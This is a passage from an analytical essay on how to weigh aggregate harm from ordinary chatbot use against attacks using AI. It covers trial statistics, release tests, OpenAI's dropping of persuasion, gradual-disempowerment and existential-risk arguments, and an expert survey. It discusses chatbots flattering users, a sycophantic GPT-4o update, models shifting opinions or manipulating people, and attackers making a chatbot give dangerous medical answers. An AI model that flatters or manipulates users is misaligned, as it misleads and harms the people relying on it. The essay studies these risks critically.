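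Among a billion users, the same difference is 10,000 extra cases a year. Larger effects are easier to detect, but detecting even a doubling of the risk would require a far bigger trial than any chatbot experiment so far.

| Cases per 10,000 people, without and with the chatbot | People needed in each group | Extra cases among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.1 | 16.5 million | 10,000 |
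| 1.0 and 1.5 | 780,000 | 50,000 |
| 1.0 and 2.0 | 235,000 | 100,000 |
| 1.0 and 5.0 | 29,000 | 400,000 |

These figures assume that researchers find every true case and flag no healthy people. If they use a program that reads messages and wrongly flags one healthy person in 2,000, each group gains about five false cases per 10,000 people. The rates being compared are then roughly 6.0 and 6.1 per 10,000, and each group needs about 95 million people. If researchers instead find only half of the true cases and raise no false alarms, each group needs about 33 million.

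A company with a billion users could run a trial after release with 16.5 million people in each of two groups, or only 3.3% of its users. It would give the new version to one randomly chosen group and keep the other on the old version. If the new version was worse, about 165 more people would fall ill during the trial, compared with 10,000 more a year if everybody had it. The company would need to know who had fallen ill, but that information is in medical records it doesn't have and perhaps shouldn't have. An independent body could match the records to the groups and give the company only the totals.

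### What can be settled before release

A developer can learn a lot about a model's behaviour before anyone uses it. Suppose the old version flatters people in 20% of its replies, and the developer wants to rule out an increase of more than one percentage point. If the new version is no worse, about 20,000 independent replies from each version would give the developer an 80% chance of ruling out such an increase, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing a version that is one point worse. The developer could generate these replies within hours, but would have to check that its grading method was reliable.

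The rule must require the developer to show that any increase is below the limit. If the developer only had to report that it had found no significant increase, the easiest way to pass would be to run a very small test.

Trials with a few thousand people can also measure, before release, how one conversation or a few weeks of use affects people's intentions, moods and habits. They link a model's behaviour to its effects, which gives a developer a reason to care whether the flattery rate is 20% or 21%. But they can't show how often the model will contribute to a suicide or a psychotic episode, or how several years of use affect a person. Testers can only partly measure loss of variety before release. They can ask a model the same question a thousand times and see how similar its answers are, but how far a society's opinions converge depends on how many people use that model.

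A release test should therefore set firm limits on behaviour and leave rare harms to monitoring after release. The right trigger depends on the response it sets off. Suppose a health service expects 100 crises a month among a large group of chatbot users, and a new model raises the true figure to 110. If the trigger is 130 cases in a month, chance alone will set it off less than once in 30 years, but the service will wait more than two years on average before detecting the increase. If the trigger is 115, the average wait is about three months, but there will be roughly one false alarm a year.

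One false alarm a year would be tolerable if it led only to an inquiry, but not if it took the product off the market. A developer can also withdraw a suspect update as a precaution while it investigates. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, so the developer loses little if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

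## Whether attackers should still come first

The main reason for putting attackers first is that a terrorist could release a pathogen that nobody can recall, while a developer can withdraw a faulty chatbot update within a day. This reason applies even if ordinary use does as much harm on average.

### Ten thousand cases a year

Suppose that ordinary use of a chatbot causes 10,000 serious cases a year, almost without fail. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year of an attacker using AI to harm a million people. The numbers are invented, and all the cases are equally grave, so the dispute about adding up trivial harms doesn't arise. The expected totals are the same:

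ordinary use: 10,000 × 1 = 10,000 cases a year

attack: 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 cases a year

Over ten years, ordinary use harms about 100,000 people. The attacker most likely harms nobody, because the chance of ten years without an attack is 0.99^10, or about 90%. Defences against attackers are therefore hard to judge. If a safeguard halved the yearly risk, the chance of ten years without an attack would rise only to 95%, so getting through a decade without one would be almost no evidence that the safeguard worked.

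The harm also falls on different people. Most victims of ordinary use chose to use the chatbot, though some, like the brother, did not. An epidemic would reach people who had never heard of the product, and a million patients at once would overwhelm hospitals. Attackers try to give no warning, while ordinary use produces early cases that a health service might notice.

Early cases matter because they let people learn. Suppose a government does nothing about either risk until it has seen the harm, and then stops it completely. If it takes three years to notice and correct the harm from ordinary use, the total over 20 years is 30,000 cases instead of 200,000. With attacks, the government has to wait for the first one, so the expected total is

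1,000,000 × (1 − 0.99^20) ≈ 182,000

Learning from experience prevents 85% of the harm from ordinary use but only 9% of the harm from attacks. A government that can prepare for only one should therefore prepare for attacks. This conclusion changes if the harm from ordinary use takes more than about 18 years to correct, or if nobody can correct it.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI applies the same reasoning when it requires a tracked risk to be "instantaneous or irremediable". It notes in its framework that experience with released models is useful, but that some new risks may need strong safeguards before they have ever caused harm. According to thezvi, Meta proposed the requirement first.

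The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion. Its Critical threshold described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. When OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, it said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead deal with the risk through its published rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In the framework itself, it argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as laws and technical standards that help people trace where a picture or video came from.

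OpenAI also said that persuasion didn't fit its criteria, but didn't say which one it failed. thezvi concluded that the only criterion that could technically explain this was the one about instantaneous or irremediable harm. He accepts the purpose of that criterion, since people can deal with some harms after they start. But he objects that people who have been persuaded may not want to undo the persuasion, and may persuade others not to.

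*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) includes further reactions. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several policy institutes, said OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks lower priority just as their models came close to posing them.

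An AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous defended the decision. He thought OpenAI could reasonably handle malicious persuasion through its terms of service, because the risk is vaguer than a weapons attack and hard to test before release. These are good reasons not to set a firm threshold. But OpenAI keeps its list of research categories partly for capabilities it can't yet measure rigorously, so difficulty of measurement is a reason to move persuasion to that list rather than drop it. The limits on campaigning and the investigations of misuse target people who break the rules, so they would miss a chatbot that shifts opinions in ordinary conversations.

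Other decisions show that persuasion can fit in a framework for severe risks. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, though the threshold covers only misuse. In May 2026, OpenAI brought back harmful manipulation as a category in the companion framework. OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory", sets no risk levels and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, all of which involve an attacker.

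### When harm weakens the means of correcting it

The case for putting attackers first depends on people noticing the harm from ordinary use while they can still undo it. Companies often learn of a fault because customers complain, but people who like being flattered may not complain. Li, Jiang and Liu point out that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so continued use doesn't prove that the user would have wanted the same thing without that influence. In the study of Claude conversations, people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. As a chatbot weakens its users' judgement, its developer can rely less on them to report the harm.

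Some losses may also become permanent before anyone measures them. The experienced doctors in the Polish study had learned to examine patients before AI arrived, so they might recover any skill they lost. Taking AI away from a doctor who trained with it from the start wouldn't give her a skill she never learned. If the older doctors had retired by then, few people could teach it to her.

OpenAI could correct the flattering GPT-4o update quickly because it still had the previous version, and users could remember how that version behaved. After ten years of small changes, the original version might be gone, and users might not remember how it behaved.

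These are reasons to doubt that correction will always work, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it has failed. The biased writing assistant moved opinions by less than half a point on a five-point scale, which is far from making people unable to change their minds. People who gave up AI became less lonely within two weeks. Anyone who argues that a harm is invisible because its victims can't recognise it should name a result that would count against the argument. One such result would be that heavy users, after several years, could still judge advice without AI as well as other people could.

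### Existential risk by accumulation

Harm that becomes irreversible before anyone notices could, at the extreme, threaten civilisation. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI might cause such a catastrophe. On the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes it abruptly, perhaps while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal such as making paperclips. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis instead has three steps, each open to a serious objection.

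1. AI causes many disruptions that are serious but survivable. Her examples include manipulation, threats to security, mass surveillance and economic instability. But AI may also repair some of the damage, for instance by improving defences against hackers, and society becomes weaker only if the net effect is harmful.
2. The disruptions make one another worse and wear down institutions, markets and trust. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that she counts only the feedback that increases the danger. People who lose their income or their privacy may also organise, protest and change the law.
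3. A modest shock then sets off failures that spread from one weakened system to the next, until society collapses for good. A permanent collapse is much harder to establish than a severe crisis. Kasirzadeh leaves the question of where the critical thresholds lie to other work, and without an answer nobody can tell whether a society is close to one.

The third objection is the most serious for an assessor, who needs something to measure. The hypothesis is still a useful warning against treating "existential" and "gradual" as opposites. But it doesn't separate harm caused by attackers from harm caused by ordinary use. Her list of disruptions includes cyberattacks, and the paperclip-making machine has no human attacker behind it.

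### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes an existential catastrophe that could happen without a sudden leap in AI abilities or a hostile AI system. People would gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government, until these no longer served human interests.

The argument starts from the premise that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. But people also have influence through votes, property and legal rights. Norway's government, for example, earns a great deal from oil but still answers to its voters.

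The next premise is that AI will remove much of the need for people. In this scenario, companies will replace workers and managers with AI systems as these outperform human experts, AI-generated material will shape culture, and officials will hand decisions to efficient systems that leave little room for democratic participation. The scenario resembles aggregate harm from ordinary use because each replacement may look sensible to the person who makes it. Jedlička, borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, objects that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. A country could insist on human judges even if AI judged better. But a company or country that refuses AI may lose out to one that accepts it.

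Finally, Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to become effectively irreversible. Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is the best objection to the scenario, but it depends on when the opposition begins. Workers can win a strike only while their employers still need them, so opposition that begins after AI has replaced most workers may come too late. Jedlička also does not expect opposition to make the transition safe. He thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology itself does comparable damage.

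Experiments with chatbots can't show whether either slow catastrophe is likely. A half-point change in opinion is not an early sign of human disempowerment, and an assessor shouldn't multiply today's small effects by the value of humanity's future.

### Resilience and earlier alarms

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* for preparing in a way that doesn't depend on one forecast. They recommend resilience, a society's ability to limit damage and recover from it. Hospitals with spare capacity, for example, could cope better with both an epidemic and a slow rise in mental breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, because such restrictions are hard to maintain and make everyone more vulnerable to a failure at one of those companies. But resilience is a weaker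 answer to an attack that kills a large share of the population, because it takes time and requires survivors.

Resilience also wastes less if an alarm proves false, as alarms about new media often have. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime and horror in films and on the radio. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and publishers adopted a strict code under public pressure. The researcher Carol Tilley later found that Wertham had manipulated his evidence.

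These episodes are a warning against regulating based on striking case histories. They don't show that the present worry is mistaken, because an AI system, unlike a comic book, can remember a person's troubles and reply to them. Research on social media suggests a more careful approach. Li, Jiang and Liu cite a study in which adolescents' use of social media was associated with better moods in some, worse moods in others, and little or no difference in the rest. An average would have hidden these differences and could have been used to support either alarm or reassurance.

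### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. Their MIT-led study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

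For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democratic norms. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if companies and governments take no further precautions. The middle column is based on the study's definitions.

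| Risk | Does it require someone who means harm? | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | No, though attackers could use them | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | No | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | No | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information spread inadvertently | No | 3.44 | 12.8% |

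Only one of the five risks requires an attacker, so the experts did not think a risk had to involve malice to be severe. But the other four are mostly about power and competition. "Overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence, came 20th for severity. It rose to eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%.

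The scale may partly explain the low severity rank. Its ten areas of harm include physical injury, financial loss and privacy, but none is specifically about mental health, friendship or lost skills. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture severe harm from a security failure than from a gradual social change. The five-year limit also favours sudden harms over those that take a decade to develop.

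The percentages deserve even more caution. The experts specialized in AI risk but weren't proven forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and the differences in severity among the top five are tiny. The definition of catastrophe also includes a $100 billion loss spread across the world economy, so a 20% chance of catastrophe doesn't mean a 20% chance of a million deaths.

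### Money, staff and secrecy

Even if attackers are the greater danger, a developer needn't spend its next dollar on stopping them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that spending $10 million to make a chatbot less flattering would prevent 1,000 serious cases a year. Spending the same sum on safeguards would reduce the yearly chance of the million-victim attack from 1% to 0.95%, preventing an expected 500 cases a year. The developer should fund the retraining first, even though the two risks are equally large. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which risks would be cheapest to reduce, so their ranking isn't enough to decide how to divide a budget.

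The two kinds of work compete for some resources. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, adds about 20% to the computing they require. Generating 20,000 replies to test for flattery takes little computing by comparison. That work may be limited more by managers' willingness to delay a popular model because of a small change in its manner.

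The two problems also call for different institutions, since a security agency is suited to defending against attackers and a public health body to studying dependence. Defence against attackers often requires secrecy. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study the nuclear risk outside a classified setting, and publishing a way round a safeguard would help the people the safeguard is meant to stop. Research on dependence needs little secrecy, and outside scientists need access to data and the freedom to publish unwelcome results.

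Still other bodies have to deal with slow changes to the economy and government. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the risk from gradual loss of control would have to be managed downstream of the AI model, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure people can meet their needs. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests competition policy and labour protections for problems that safeguards on models can't solve. However, the experts gave developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, the main responsibility for nearly every risk, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable.

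### An attacker among dependent users

Separate institutions could overlook dangers that arise when the two kinds of harm combine. Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that misuse, accidents and slow social changes might together do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. He considers this plausible enough to investigate but does not forecast it, and he deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong. Harms can also limit one another, as when a well-publicised attack makes people trust chatbots less.

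Suppose that 50 million people take medical advice from one chatbot, and an attacker has a 1% chance each year of making it give dangerous answers. If 2% of users follow those answers without checking them, the attack harms a million people:

expected harm = 0.01 × 50,000,000 × 0.02 = 10,000 cases a year

If users gradually become more dependent and the share who don't check rises to 4%, the expected harm doubles to 20,000 cases, even though the attacker is no more capable. The extra 10,000 cases equal the yearly harm from ordinary use in the earlier comparison. A security team that tested only the chatbot's defences would miss this increase, and so would a health survey in any year without an attack.

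Spreading the users equally among five separately protected chatbots would reduce the damage from any one attack by four-fifths, but the expected total damage from attacks would stay the same if each chatbot still had a 1% yearly chance of being compromised. Persuading more people to check important advice with a doctor or pharmacist would reduce both, and would catch some of the chatbots' ordinary mistakes.
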